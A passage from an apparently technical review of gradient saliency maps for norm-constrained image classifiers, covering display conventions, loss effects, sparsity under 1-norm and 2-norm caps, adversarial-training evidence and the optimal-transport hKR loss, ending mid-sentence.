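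*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows maps in both common styles, one with absolute values and one with different colours for positive and negative entries. Taking absolute values changes neither the 1-norm nor the 2-norm of the gradient, so it does not make one constraint's maps stronger or weaker than the other's. But it removes the part of the pattern carried by the signs. In a map for turning a 7 into a 1, the pixels to darken and the pixels to brighten would look the same. *A matter of attitude* (2023) recommends two separate images, one for the pixels that raise the predicted class's score when brightened and one for those that raise it when darkened.

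For a loss gradient, these meanings are reversed, because brightening a pixel with a positive entry raises the loss. The colours also vary between papers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used blue for positive entries and red for negative ones in its MNIST maps. Brightening a red pixel therefore lowers the loss in those maps but raises it in the maps of Anil and colleagues.

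MNIST images have one channel, but colour photographs have three, so a saliency map has to combine three derivatives at each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, while *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) adds up the absolute values. The two rules can rank pixels differently. A pixel with derivatives $(0.5, 0, 0)$ gets 0.5 under both rules, but one with $(0.3, -0.3, 0.3)$ gets 0.3 under the first and 0.9 under the second. Adding the absolute values also preserves the gradient's 1-norm, which an infinity-norm constraint limits. Keeping only the largest can discard up to two thirds of that norm.

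*Extreme values.* Smilkov and colleagues capped values at the 99th percentile. The same cap appears in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), and *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) applies it to every method it compares, to keep the comparison fair. Tsipras and colleagues instead clipped the gradients for their colour photographs at three standard deviations from the mean.

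Some displays also remove small values. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets everything below the 80th percentile to the lowest displayed value. In an MNIST map, this would blank out about 627 of the 784 pixels. The map would look sparse even if the gradient were not, so this kind of display is unsuitable for comparing how sparse the gradients are under the two constraints.

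The last step in drawing a saliency map is usually to rescale its values to between 0 and 1. If the software rescales each map separately, strong and weak gradients get the same maximum brightness. Scaling can also affect a map of the difference between two classes. Smilkov and colleagues scaled the gradients of two logits to between 0 and 1 before subtracting one from the other. This gives both classes equal weight but removes the relative size of the two gradients, so the result is no longer proportional to the gradient of the logit difference.

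### What rescaling can and cannot fix

The table shows how strongly a stroke appears in four hypothetical gradients for an MNIST image, as a percentage of full colour. In each gradient, 100 pixels form a recognisable stroke, and all other pixels are zero except for a few outliers. The signs are evenly mixed, so the average entry is zero. On the shared scale, full colour corresponds to an entry of 10.

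| Gradient | Shared scale | Scaled to its own maximum | Clipped at its own 99th percentile | Clipped at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke of size 10, no outliers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Stroke of size 0.1, no outliers | 1% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Stroke of size 0.1, 4 outliers of size 10 | 1% | 1% | 100% | 5% |
| Stroke of size 0.1, 12 outliers of size 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

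The faint stroke without outliers is invisible on the shared scale, since 1% of full colour is only two or three of the 255 brightness steps on an ordinary screen. Scaling the map to its own maximum makes it identical to the strong one, so the difference in strength between the two maps does not indicate how clear their patterns are.

With four outliers, scaling to the maximum does not help, because the maximum is still 10. Clipping at the 99th percentile works because it affects the largest 1% of the pixels, about eight in an MNIST image, which includes all four outliers. Twelve outliers exceed that limit, so the ceiling stays at 10 in the last row. Clipping at three standard deviations helps little in either case, because the outliers increase the standard deviation.

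A 2-norm constraint does not rule out the maps with outliers. The gradient with four outliers has a 1-norm of 50 and a 2-norm of about 20, so a 2-norm-constrained network with $K = 20.1$ could produce it. If infinity-norm maps do have more dominant pixels than 2-norm maps, the difference must come from how the constraint and the training distribute the gradient over the pixels, not from preserving the gradient's length.

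Scaling each map separately removes any difference that comes from multiplying the whole gradient by a positive number. This includes the direct effect of $K$, the tighter limit that the infinity-norm places on gradients spread over many pixels, and any variation in gradient length between images and targets. Scaling does not change which entries are nonzero, their signs, or their relative sizes. Clipping does change the relative sizes, so it can hide a real difference in how concentrated the gradients are under the two constraints. No display can recover a map when the gradient is exactly zero, as can happen with the loss that Anil and colleagues used for their infinity-norm networks.

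### How the loss changes the map

The 2-norm maps show the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For the infinity-norm networks, Anil and colleagues mention a hinge loss, which penalises the network until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by a set margin. The two losses combine the gradients of the logits differently, so they would give different maps even for the same network.

Let $y_i$ be the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $t$ the target. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

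$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = \sum_{i \ne t} p_i\,(\nabla y_i - \nabla y_t).$$

Each class $c$ other than the target contributes $\nabla y_c - \nabla y_t$, weighted by its probability $p_c$. The weights add up to $1 - p_t$, so the map fades as the network becomes more confident in the target, though in exact arithmetic the weights never reach zero. If the network is confident in another class $c$, then $p_c$ is close to 1 and the map is close to $\nabla y_c - \nabla y_t$.

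The hinge loss is

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \sum_{i \ne t} \max\bigl(0,\; \kappa - (y_t - y_i)\bigr),$$

where $\kappa$ is the required margin. With $K = 1000$, Anil and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 100 or 300. The gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{hinge}} = \sum_{i \in V} (\nabla y_i - \nabla y_t),$$

where $V$ contains every rival that the target does not yet lead by $\kappa$. Each of these rivals has a weight of 1 however close it is to the margin, and all others have a weight of 0. The gradient therefore does not fade gradually. Once the target leads every rival by more than $\kappa$, the gradient is exactly zero and the map is blank.

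Suppose a classifier for three digits gives logits of 120 for 3, 40 for 5 and 10 for 8, and the margin is 100. With 3 as the target, its lead over 8 is more than the margin, but its lead over 5 is only 80. The hinge map shows $\nabla y_5 - \nabla y_3$ at full strength, while the cross-entropy map gives the same difference a weight of about $10^{-35}$. Rescaling would not reliably recover it, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of 3 to exactly 1, which removes the $\nabla y_3$ term and leaves an incomplete gradient.

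With 8 as the target, the cross-entropy map is almost exactly $\nabla y_3 - \nabla y_8$, which shows how to change the network's prediction from 3 to 8. The hinge map is $\nabla y_3 + \nabla y_5 - 2\nabla y_8$, which weights the comparisons with 3 and 5 equally, although the network already assigns 5 a very low probability. The loss therefore affects the pattern of the map as well as its strength, and scaling each map separately does not remove the difference in pattern.

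The loss also affects how uniform the maps are. Suppose the singular values of a network's Jacobian are all close to $K$, as they were in the GroupSort networks of Anil and colleagues with $K = 10$. Any combination of logit gradients then has a length of about $K$ times the 2-norm of its coefficients. If the network is confident, a cross-entropy map for a wrong target has coefficients close to 1 and −1, so its length is about $1.41K$, or between 12.7 and 14.1 for singular values between 9 and 10. Nine of the ten maps for an image would have nearly the same length, while the map for the correct digit would be almost blank.

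For a hinge map with $m$ rivals in $V$, the coefficients are $m$ ones and a single $-m$, with a 2-norm of $\sqrt{m^2 + m}$:

| Rivals within the margin or ahead of the target | Length of the hinge map |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $1.41K$ |
| 3 | $3.46K$ |
| 9 | $9.49K$ |

The length of the nonblank maps can therefore vary by a factor of 6.7 even if all the logit gradients are equally long. Infinity-norm-constrained networks need not have such steady logit gradients, so the coefficients apply to them directly but the lengths do not. If the infinity-norm maps varied in strength, the hinge loss could have caused some or all of the variation. The amount it caused depends on the logits, which Anil and colleagues do not report. If the logits of the wrong digits all lie within $\kappa$ of one another, then $m = 9$ for every wrong target and the hinge loss adds no variation among those maps.

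Anil and colleagues mention the hinge loss only briefly, so it is also unclear whether they displayed its gradient or only used it for training. If they trained with the hinge loss but displayed the cross-entropy gradient, the map for the correct digit would be blank for any image on which the network had reached its margin of 100 or 300, while the maps for the wrong digits would be at full strength.

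Displaying the gradient of a logit or a logit difference avoids these problems, since neither depends on the loss once training is over. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) shows separate maps of the class-output gradient and the loss gradient for a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so readers can see what the loss contributes. The training loss can still affect what the network learns, because the hinge loss has zero gradient for an image that has reached the margin, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows.

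### Other differences between the networks

The value of $K$ may have differed too. Anil and colleagues used $K = 1000$ for their infinity-norm robustness experiments and tried 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for ordinary classification. Scaling each map separately removes the direct effect of $K$ on brightness, but $K$ also limits how confident the network can be. Any two MNIST images are at most 28 apart in the 2-norm, so in a 2-norm-constrained network with $K = 0.1$, one digit's lead over another can change by at most 4 between any two images. If the correct digit leads all nine others by 2, its probability is only 0.45, and its cross-entropy map is still at more than half strength. With $K = 10$, the lead can change by almost 400, which is enough for that map to disappear. Depending on $K$, the same constraint can therefore produce ten visible maps for an image or only nine.

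The networks probably also differed in accuracy. The table below gives the MNIST test errors of the fully connected MaxMin networks that Anil and colleagues trained.

| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained, in the classification experiments | 1.47% |
| 2-norm-constrained, with Björck orthonormalization | 1.25% |
| Infinity-norm-constrained, in the classification experiments | 2.28% |
| Infinity-norm-constrained, $K = 1000$, hinge loss with $\kappa = 100$ | 1.9% |
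| Infinity-norm-constrained, $K = 1000$, hinge loss with $\kappa = 300$ | 5.3% |

Anil and colleagues do not specify which infinity-norm network they used for the maps. Every candidate in the table makes at least 1.5 times as many errors as the 2-norm-constrained network, and the last makes more than four times as many. The activation could matter even more, since the two hinge-loss networks had errors of 6.2% and 16.9% with ReLU. A less accurate network may have learned cruder features, which alone could make its maps harder to read. Anil and colleagues also observe that networks are often easier to train under a 2-norm constraint. This would be an advantage of the 2-norm, but one unrelated to a uniform gradient scale.

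A limited literature search found no later work that shows maps from both constraints side by side. Some later papers, such as *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019), consider only the 2-norm.

The closest comparison comes from adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues trained MNIST networks against changes with an infinity-norm of up to 0.3 and against changes with a 2-norm of up to 1.5. They found that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features, while those of standard networks looked noisy. They do not say in the captions which norm each gradient map belongs to. They do show separate results for the two norms for images altered strongly to raise the loss, but these are not gradient maps. Even a labelled pair of gradient maps would not show which norm gives clearer maps in norm-constrained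 networks, because adversarial training does not cap the slope everywhere.

A direct test would take little work, because *LNets* offers both orthonormal and infinity-norm layers for the same fully connected classifier and sets $K$ with a single parameter. Researchers could train both versions with the same loss, tune them to similar accuracy and display the gradient of the same logit difference for the same images, once on a shared scale and once with each map scaled separately. The variation in gradient length between maps would show whether the 2-norm's scale is more uniform across images and targets. The share of each gradient in its largest 1% of pixels would show whether 2-norm gradients are also more uniform within a map. Researchers could compare the patterns themselves using Spearman rank correlation, one of the measures in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which is unaffected by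 overall scale because it depends only on how the pixels rank.

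## How the norm decides which pixels carry the gradient

The norm can change the pattern of a saliency map as well as its brightness. A limit on the gradient's 1-norm can favor putting the whole gradient on a few pixels, while a limit on its 2-norm usually favors spreading it over every pixel that helps.

### The same class difference under two caps

Suppose images have three pixels, and images of class A are brighter on average than images of class B by $d = (0.6, 0.5, 0.1)$. A linear scorer with weights $w$ scores A images higher than B images by $w \cdot d$ on average, and its saliency map is $w$ for every image.

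If $w$ may have a 2-norm of at most 1, the lead is largest when $w$ points along $d$. Then $w \approx (0.76, 0.64, 0.13)$, the lead is 0.79, and the map shows the whole difference. If $w$ may have a 1-norm of at most 1, the absolute values of the weights can sum to at most 1, and each unit of weight on pixel $i$ adds $d_i$ to the lead. The lead is then largest when all the weight is on the first pixel, where $d_i$ is largest. This gives $w = (1, 0, 0)$, a lead of 0.6 and a map with a single dot, although the second pixel is almost as informative.

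Adding a small weight to a second pixel forces a larger cut in the first weight under the 1-norm cap than under the 2-norm cap. Suppose the weights start at $(1,0,0)$. Raising the second pixel's weight to 0.1 adds 0.05 to the lead. To stay within the 2-norm cap, the first weight has to fall by only 0.005, which lowers the lead by 0.003. Under the 1-norm cap it has to fall by 0.1, which lowers the lead by 0.06.

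The dot is also less stable than the full picture. If the difference were $(0.5, 0.6, 0.1)$, the dot would move to the second pixel, while the 2-norm weights would change only slightly. If the first two differences were equal, the 1-norm scorer could divide its weight between them in any way without affecting the lead. Such ties matter for MNIST because its digits are nearly black and white, so two individual digits often differ by close to 1 at many pixels. The 1-norm cap then allows a dot, a whole stroke or anything in between.

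### Why training spreads the weight again

A scorer that uses only one pixel may do badly on individual images. Suppose the average difference comes from two pairs of images, with differences $(1, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.8, 0.1)$. Using only the first pixel gives leads of 1 and 0.2, so the second pair is close to an error. Maximising the smaller lead under the same 1-norm cap gives $w \approx (0.43, 0.57, 0)$ and a lead of 0.54 for both pairs. This scorer uses two pixels but still ignores the weakest. Under the 2-norm cap, the solution is about $(0.59, 0.79, 0.13)$, which uses all three pixels and gives both pairs a lead of 0.77.

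With $n$ pairs, the 1-norm problem always has a solution with at most $n$ nonzero weights, a standard property of linear programs. MNIST has 60,000 training images and only 784 pixels per image, so this bound does not guarantee a sparse solution there.

A margin loss weakens the pressure further, because increasing a lead beyond the margin doesn't reduce the loss. Equal weights of ⅓ give leads of 0.43 and 0.37. With a margin of 0.3, the hinge loss is zero for both these weights and the sparser ones, so it doesn't favour a sparse map. Anil and colleagues trained their infinity-norm-constrained networks with margins of 0.1 and 0.3 times the cap. Whether those margins were as easy to reach on MNIST depends on the images. Cross-entropy has no such cutoff, but it falls most when the smallest leads improve, which again favours using several pixels.

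A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, so each saliency map can be sparse even if the network uses each pixel for at least one image.

### How an attack becomes a penalty

Most of the evidence on norms and sparsity comes from adversarial training. Let $g$ be the loss gradient at an image $x$. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta .$$

To first order, an attacker with a budget of $\epsilon$ can therefore raise the loss by at most $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of $g$. Training on the attacked images approximately minimises the average of

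$$L(x) + \epsilon\,\|g\|_q ,$$

with $q=1$ for infinity-norm attacks and $q=2$ for 2-norm attacks. The dual norm, which a norm-constrained network caps, appears here as a penalty. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove the first-order correspondence for every $p$-norm.

A 1-norm penalty pushes on small entries as hard as on large ones. If $g = (0.8, 0.1)$, reducing the second entry by 0.01 lowers the 1-norm by 0.01 but the 2-norm by only about 0.001. A 2-norm penalty pushes less on an entry as it shrinks, so driving the entry all the way to zero gains little.

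*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the worst infinity-norm attack of size $\epsilon$ on a linear classifier lowers the lead by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. In the three-pixel example, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.2$ has the same effect as subtracting 0.2 from each pixel's difference, which leaves $(0.4, 0.3, -0.1)$. The attacker can shift the third pixel by more than the two classes differ there, so putting any weight on it lowers the lead under attack. If the 2-norm of the weights is at most 1, the best weights become $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. A 2-norm attack of the same size lowers the lead by $0.2\|w\|_2$ whatever the direction of $w$, so the best weights remain $(0.76, 0.64, 0.13)$.

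For other classifiers, the approximation can fail. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) bounds its error by $\lambda\epsilon^2/2$ for changes with a 2-norm of at most $\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ limits how fast the loss gradient can change. An infinity-norm attack of size 0.3 on MNIST can have a 2-norm of 8.4, so the bound is too loose to be useful unless $\lambda$ is tiny, and a network with ReLU kinks may have no finite $\lambda$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that the first-order predictions closely matched their experiments. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) avoids the approximation by using an upper bound that contains the dual norm, but this bound is tight only for linear classifiers.

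The penalty also acts on the loss gradient, which shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident, even if its logit gradients keep the same pattern. A smaller loss gradient after adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that the pattern has changed.

Gong and colleagues first choose a penalty for the gradient, then derive the attack that produces it. Their *group norm* divides the image into patches and adds up the Euclidean lengths of the patches' gradients. For example, with two patches of two pixels each, the gradients $(3,4\,|\,0,0)$ and $(3,0\,|\,0,4)$ both have a 1-norm of 7 and a 2-norm of 5, but the group norm is 5 for the first and 7 for the second. The penalty therefore favours gradients that cluster in a few patches. Their *elastic net* adds a multiple of the squared 2-norm to the 1-norm, which should make the choice of pixels more stable.

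### Measuring sparsity

Three measures of sparsity are common in this literature. The simplest is the share of gradient entries whose absolute value falls below a fixed threshold. Unlike the other two, it depends on the gradient's scale. It rises whenever the whole gradient shrinks, even if the pattern stays the same, so it can make a weak gradient look sparse.

The *Gini index*, which economists use for income inequality, starts from the absolute values $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}$ in ascending order:

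$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\cdot\frac{n-k+\frac12}{n}.$$

*Hoyer sparsity* compares the 1-norm with the 2-norm:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt n - \|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt n - 1}.$$

Both are zero if all the entries have the same absolute value. If only one entry is nonzero, Hoyer sparsity is 1 and the Gini index is $1 - 1/n$. For the weights in the three-pixel example, they give:

| Weights | Gini index | Hoyer sparsity |
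|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| $(0.76, 0.64, 0.13)$, 2-norm cap | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, 2-norm cap and infinity-norm attack | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| $(1, 0, 0)$, 1-norm cap | 0.67 | 1 |

Pure noise is a useful reference point for larger images. If the entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the Gini index is about 0.41 and Hoyer sparsity is about 0.2. Neither measure depends on where the large entries are, so shuffling the pixels of a clear map would leave its sparsity unchanged.

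### Experiments with adversarially trained networks

Tsipras and colleagues show how defending against an infinity-norm attack can make a classifier give up useful features. In their constructed task, one strong feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class 95% of the time. Many weak features lean only slightly towards the class and are mostly noise. With 784 weak features of unit variance, each leaning by 0.107, a classifier that averages them is right more than 99% of the time. An infinity-norm attack of 0.214 reverses the lean of every weak feature, and the averaging classifier is then right at most 1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is robust to this attack and has an accuracy of 95%. Its gradient is nonzero only at that feature, whereas the averaging classifier's gradient covers all 784 weak features.

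The weak features are easier to attack than the strong feature in the infinity-norm, but harder in the 2-norm. Cancelling the lean of every weak feature takes a change of 0.107 in the infinity-norm and 3 in the 2-norm, while cancelling the strong feature takes a change of 1 in either.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to tell the digit 5 from 7. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the digit, while infinity-norm adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.2$ gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They did not measure the sparsity of their deep networks' loss gradients, and the attacks used in training differed in strength as well as in norm. On CIFAR-10, the 2-norm attack was limited to 0.314, while the infinity-norm attack was limited to 4/255, which allows changes with a 2-norm of up to 0.87. A visible difference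 between the two networks' gradient maps would therefore not show the effect of the norm alone.

Chalasani and colleagues offer a more general theory of the same effect, again for single-layer models. They define a feature's strength as the average of its product with the label (+1 or −1), and compute the expected effect of one training step on its weight. If the weights of a group of features already have the right sign, the step shrinks them on average whenever $\epsilon$ exceeds the group's average strength, and the shrinkage grows with the excess. The theorem requires the group to be independent of the other features given the label, and it describes a single step rather than the weights at the end of training.

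Their experiments go beyond single-layer models. They compared adversarial training with ordinary training and with *1-norm weight regularization*, which adds the absolute values of the network's weights to the loss. The maps came from Integrated Gradients, so the results bear only indirectly on plain gradients. Most of an MNIST digit is black, which makes the maps sparse under any training method, so Chalasani and colleagues reported the increase in the Gini index over ordinary training:

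| Dataset and model | Adversarial training: Gini increase | Accuracy lost (points) | Weight regularization: Gini increase | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, deep network | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom (table of attributes), logistic regression | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
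| Spambase (table of word counts), logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Weight regularization works almost as well as adversarial training in logistic regression, where the gradient is proportional to the weights and a zero weight gives a zero entry in the map. In the image networks, it has between a fifteenth and about a quarter of the effect of adversarial training. A pixel in a deep network influences the output along many paths, so removing most of them still leaves a gradient. If each of 1,024 first-layer units keeps only 1% of its 784 input weights, chosen at random, the chance that a given pixel has no remaining weights is about 0.00003, so every pixel probably still has a path to the output.

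Gong and colleagues measured plain gradients. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network, on ImageNette, a collection of photographs in ten ImageNet classes:

| Training | Gini index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.465 | 89.0% |
| 1-norm penalty, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 0.567 | 90.5% |
| 1-norm penalty, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.620 | 84.1% |
| 1-norm penalty, $\epsilon = 0.10$ | 0.655 | 78.9% |
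| Group norm, $\epsilon = 0.10$ | 0.501 | 86.8% |
| Elastic net, $\epsilon_1 = 0.01$, $\epsilon_2 = 0.05$ | 0.574 | 87.7% |

The standard network's gradients are only a little sparser than noise. The mildest infinity-norm attack raised the Gini index by 0.10 with no loss of accuracy, and stronger attacks increased sparsity further but reduced accuracy by growing amounts. The group norm had a smaller effect, as expected, because this penalty favours whole patches over single pixels.

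They produced the penalties through attacks. When they instead added the penalty directly to the training loss, the maps remained unstructured, which they attributed to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. Training with the attack and training with the penalty may therefore produce different networks even if the two are equivalent to first order. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the two correspond in practice, but they compared accuracy and vulnerability to attack, not maps.

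Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. They let the amount of data and the number of units grow while $\epsilon$ and the weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, shrink to zero at matching rates. They prove that the trained networks then approach, at least along a subsequence, a classifier $f$ with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

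$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_q + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B},$$

up to a constant scaling of the first term. The second term, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay cost at which a network of this kind can represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to $\epsilon$. For a linear classifier and infinity-norm attacks, the sum becomes $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$, the same mixture of norms that produced $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$.

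In this limit, the norm only affects which classifier is selected among those that fit the data equally well. The theorem covers cross-entropy, but with that loss the class probabilities determine the best logit at every point, so only one classifier fits best. The penalty can still matter in practice, because real training uses finite data and a positive $\epsilon$. The theorem is about a variant of adversarial training that is equivalent to the usual method only for certain losses, although the two behaved similarly in experiments.

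Lunk and colleagues illustrate the selection with points in a plane. In a central square, both labels are equally likely, so the data do not determine where the class boundary runs. After infinity-norm training, the boundary there ran parallel to the axes, so the gradient involved one coordinate at a time. After 2-norm training, it ran roughly diagonally.

They then trained one-hidden-layer networks to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The Hoyer sparsity of the input gradients was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 with the variant in the theorem. Normally distributed noise of the same size would have a sparsity of about 0.21, so the gradients became sparser, but only about as sparse as noise.

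In two deeper networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a larger infinity-norm budget lowered the gradient's average 1-norm and raised both the thresholded and the Hoyer sparsity. The rise in Hoyer sparsity is the stronger evidence because a weaker gradient alone cannot cause it. In the ImageNet network examined more closely, most entries were close to zero, but very few were exactly zero.

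Lunk and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 2-norm attacks. Training against these attacks again affected accuracy, robustness and the gradient's 1-norm, but Hoyer sparsity did not change significantly and even fell as the budget grew. Changing only the weight decay had little effect. Of the experiments here, the comparison between attack norms gives the most direct evidence that the norm affects the gradient's pattern, because the architecture and data stayed the same.

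### From an average penalty to a hard cap

These results concern a penalty on the average gradient norm, whereas a norm-constrained network has a cap on the gradient norm at every input. A penalty allows a large gradient at one image if the gradients elsewhere are small. For example, gradients with 1-norms of 0.2 and 3.8 at two images incur the same penalty as two gradients with a 1-norm of 2, but a cap of 2 rules out the first combination. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images, whereas a cap applies to both.

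A gradient penalty always favors a smaller gradient, while a cap has no effect on a gradient that stays below it. If an infinity-norm-constrained network can reach its margins while staying below the cap, the constraint does not force its gradient to concentrate on a few pixels. The sparsity results for penalties should therefore carry over best where the loss keeps pushing the gradient up to the cap. Suppose the output changes between two images by the full amount the infinity-norm cap allows, $K$ times the largest pixel difference. Along the straight line between them, the gradient can then be nonzero only at the pixels that differ most, as in the linear example. If many pixels tie for the largest difference, the gradient can still cover them all.

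The way these networks enforce the cap is another reason for caution. They limit the 1-norm of each row of weights, which resembles the 1-norm weight regularization that had little effect on sparsity in the deep networks of Chalasani and colleagues. Unlike weight regularization, the row limits guarantee a bound on the gradient's 1-norm, but that bound still allows a gradient with small values at many pixels. Anil and colleagues report similar maps under both norms, which is consistent with this, but the evidence is weak because no infinity-norm map was published.

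The finding for 2-norm attacks transfers more easily. A vector's 2-norm doesn't depend on its direction, so penalising or capping the gradient's 2-norm doesn't favour a gradient concentrated on one pixel over one of the same length spread across many. Any sparsity in a 2-norm-constrained network's maps must come from the data, the loss or the rest of the architecture.

### What a sparse map can leave out

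Deleting small entries from a finished saliency map can hide evidence the network uses. Gong and colleagues tested the effect by removing pixels in the order given by the map and measuring how the output changed. Sparsifying the map lowered its score by 3% after 20 removal steps and by 36% after 100. Training the network to have a sparse gradient avoids this problem, because the map still shows the whole gradient. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, the robust classifier's map is a single dot that leaves out 784 informative features. The map is still faithful because the classifier does not use those features, though its accuracy is lower as a result.

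The defence is weaker for deep networks, where the remaining entries are small but not zero. Suppose 1% of the 150,528 entries in the gradient of a colour photograph have size 1 and the rest have size 0.01. The map looks almost black, yet the small entries make up about half of the gradient's 1-norm. If every pixel changes by the same small amount, each in the direction that adds to the effect, about half of the total effect comes from pixels that look irrelevant to a viewer. The same entries make up only 1% of the squared 2-norm, so they contribute little to the effect of a change along the gradient.

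A gradient can also be exactly zero at a pixel that the network would use if another pixel changed. For example, a network can use MaxMin to output exactly the larger of two pixels. For the image $(0.9, 0.8)$, its gradient is $(1, 0)$, but setting the first pixel to 0 lowers the output only from 0.9 to 0.8, because the second pixel is then the larger. The gradient map is accurate for small changes but misleading for this large one. The map can also change abruptly, since the images $(0.81, 0.80)$ and $(0.80, 0.81)$ have the same output but gradients of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a related trade-off in real networks, where adversarial training made maps sparser and more stable under image noise but could make them less stable relative to changes in the output.

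Gong and colleagues provide two measurements relevant to the objection. The first used synthetic images in which they knew which regions identified the class and which only showed where the object was. Training with the 1-norm penalty lowered recall, the share of relevant pixels that the map highlighted, from 9.9% to 6.4% when all these regions counted as relevant, but raised it from 44% to 65% when only the identifying regions did. The sparser maps had lost mainly location information. These scores compare the maps with the design of the images, so they do not show whether the network itself had stopped using location.

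The second measurement, DiffROAR, compares the accuracy of new networks trained on ImageNette photographs with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels removed. A higher score means that the map ranked the more informative pixels first. The score was 1.81 points for standard training and 2.95 for the mildest 1-norm penalty, but only 1.97 for the strongest, which had the sparsest maps. The elastic net reached the highest score, 3.24, with only moderate sparsity. Some sparsity therefore improved the ranking, but more sparsity removed most of that gain. Because the new networks learn from the altered images, the score measures how much information the pixels hold about the class, which may differ from what the original network used.

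## The gradient as the direction of a change of class

A norm constraint limits the gradient's length, but training determines its direction. Serrurier and colleagues argue that, with a suitable loss, the gradient of a perfectly trained two-class network points along the change that would turn an image into a member of the other class. A saliency map would then show what has to change in the image for the network to classify it differently. Their argument relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

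### Optimal transport between two classes

Suppose each image of class A is a pile of earth and each image of class B is a hole of the same volume. A *transport plan* $\pi$ specifies how much earth goes from each pile to each hole, and every pile and hole has to come out even. Moving earth costs its amount times the distance. The *1-Wasserstein distance* between the classes is the lowest possible average cost:

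$$W(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\pi}\,\|x-z\|_2 ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the distributions of A and B images, and $\pi$ pairs each image $x$ from A with one or more images $z$ from B.

A second problem has the same answer. Find a score $f$ with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 that is as high as possible on A and as low as possible on B:

$$W(\mu,\nu) = \max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu} f(z).$$

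The scores $f(x)$ and $f(z)$ differ by at most $\|x-z\|_2$, so under any transport plan, the average score of A exceeds that of B by at most the average distance between paired images. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the largest possible difference in average score equals the smallest possible average distance. A score and a plan that attain these values must satisfy $f(x) - f(z) = \|x-z\|_2$ for every pair in the plan, so the score falls from an image to its partner as fast as the constraint allows.

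Suppose six images lie on a line, with A at positions 0, 1 and 4, and B at 3, 6 and 7. The best score is $f(x) = 3.5 - x$, plus any constant, and $W$ is about 3.67. With a threshold of zero, this score misclassifies the A image at 4, which scores −0.5, and the B image at 3, which scores 0.5. No other threshold separates the classes. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem on a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, whose transport scores overlapped even though the crescents are easy to separate.

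### The hKR loss

Their remedy was to add a hinge term, which gives the *hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein* (hKR) loss:

$$L_{\text{hKR}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu} f - \mathbb{E}_{\mu} f + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\max\bigl(0,\ m - y f(x)\bigr),$$

where $y$ is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The first two terms are the negative of A's average lead, so reducing them pushes the classes' scores apart. The last term penalises every image whose score is not on the correct side of zero by at least the margin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training minimises the loss over 1-Lipschitz functions, in practice networks with orthonormal layers and GroupSort.

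With $m = 0.4$, a better score for the six images takes these values and is linear in between:

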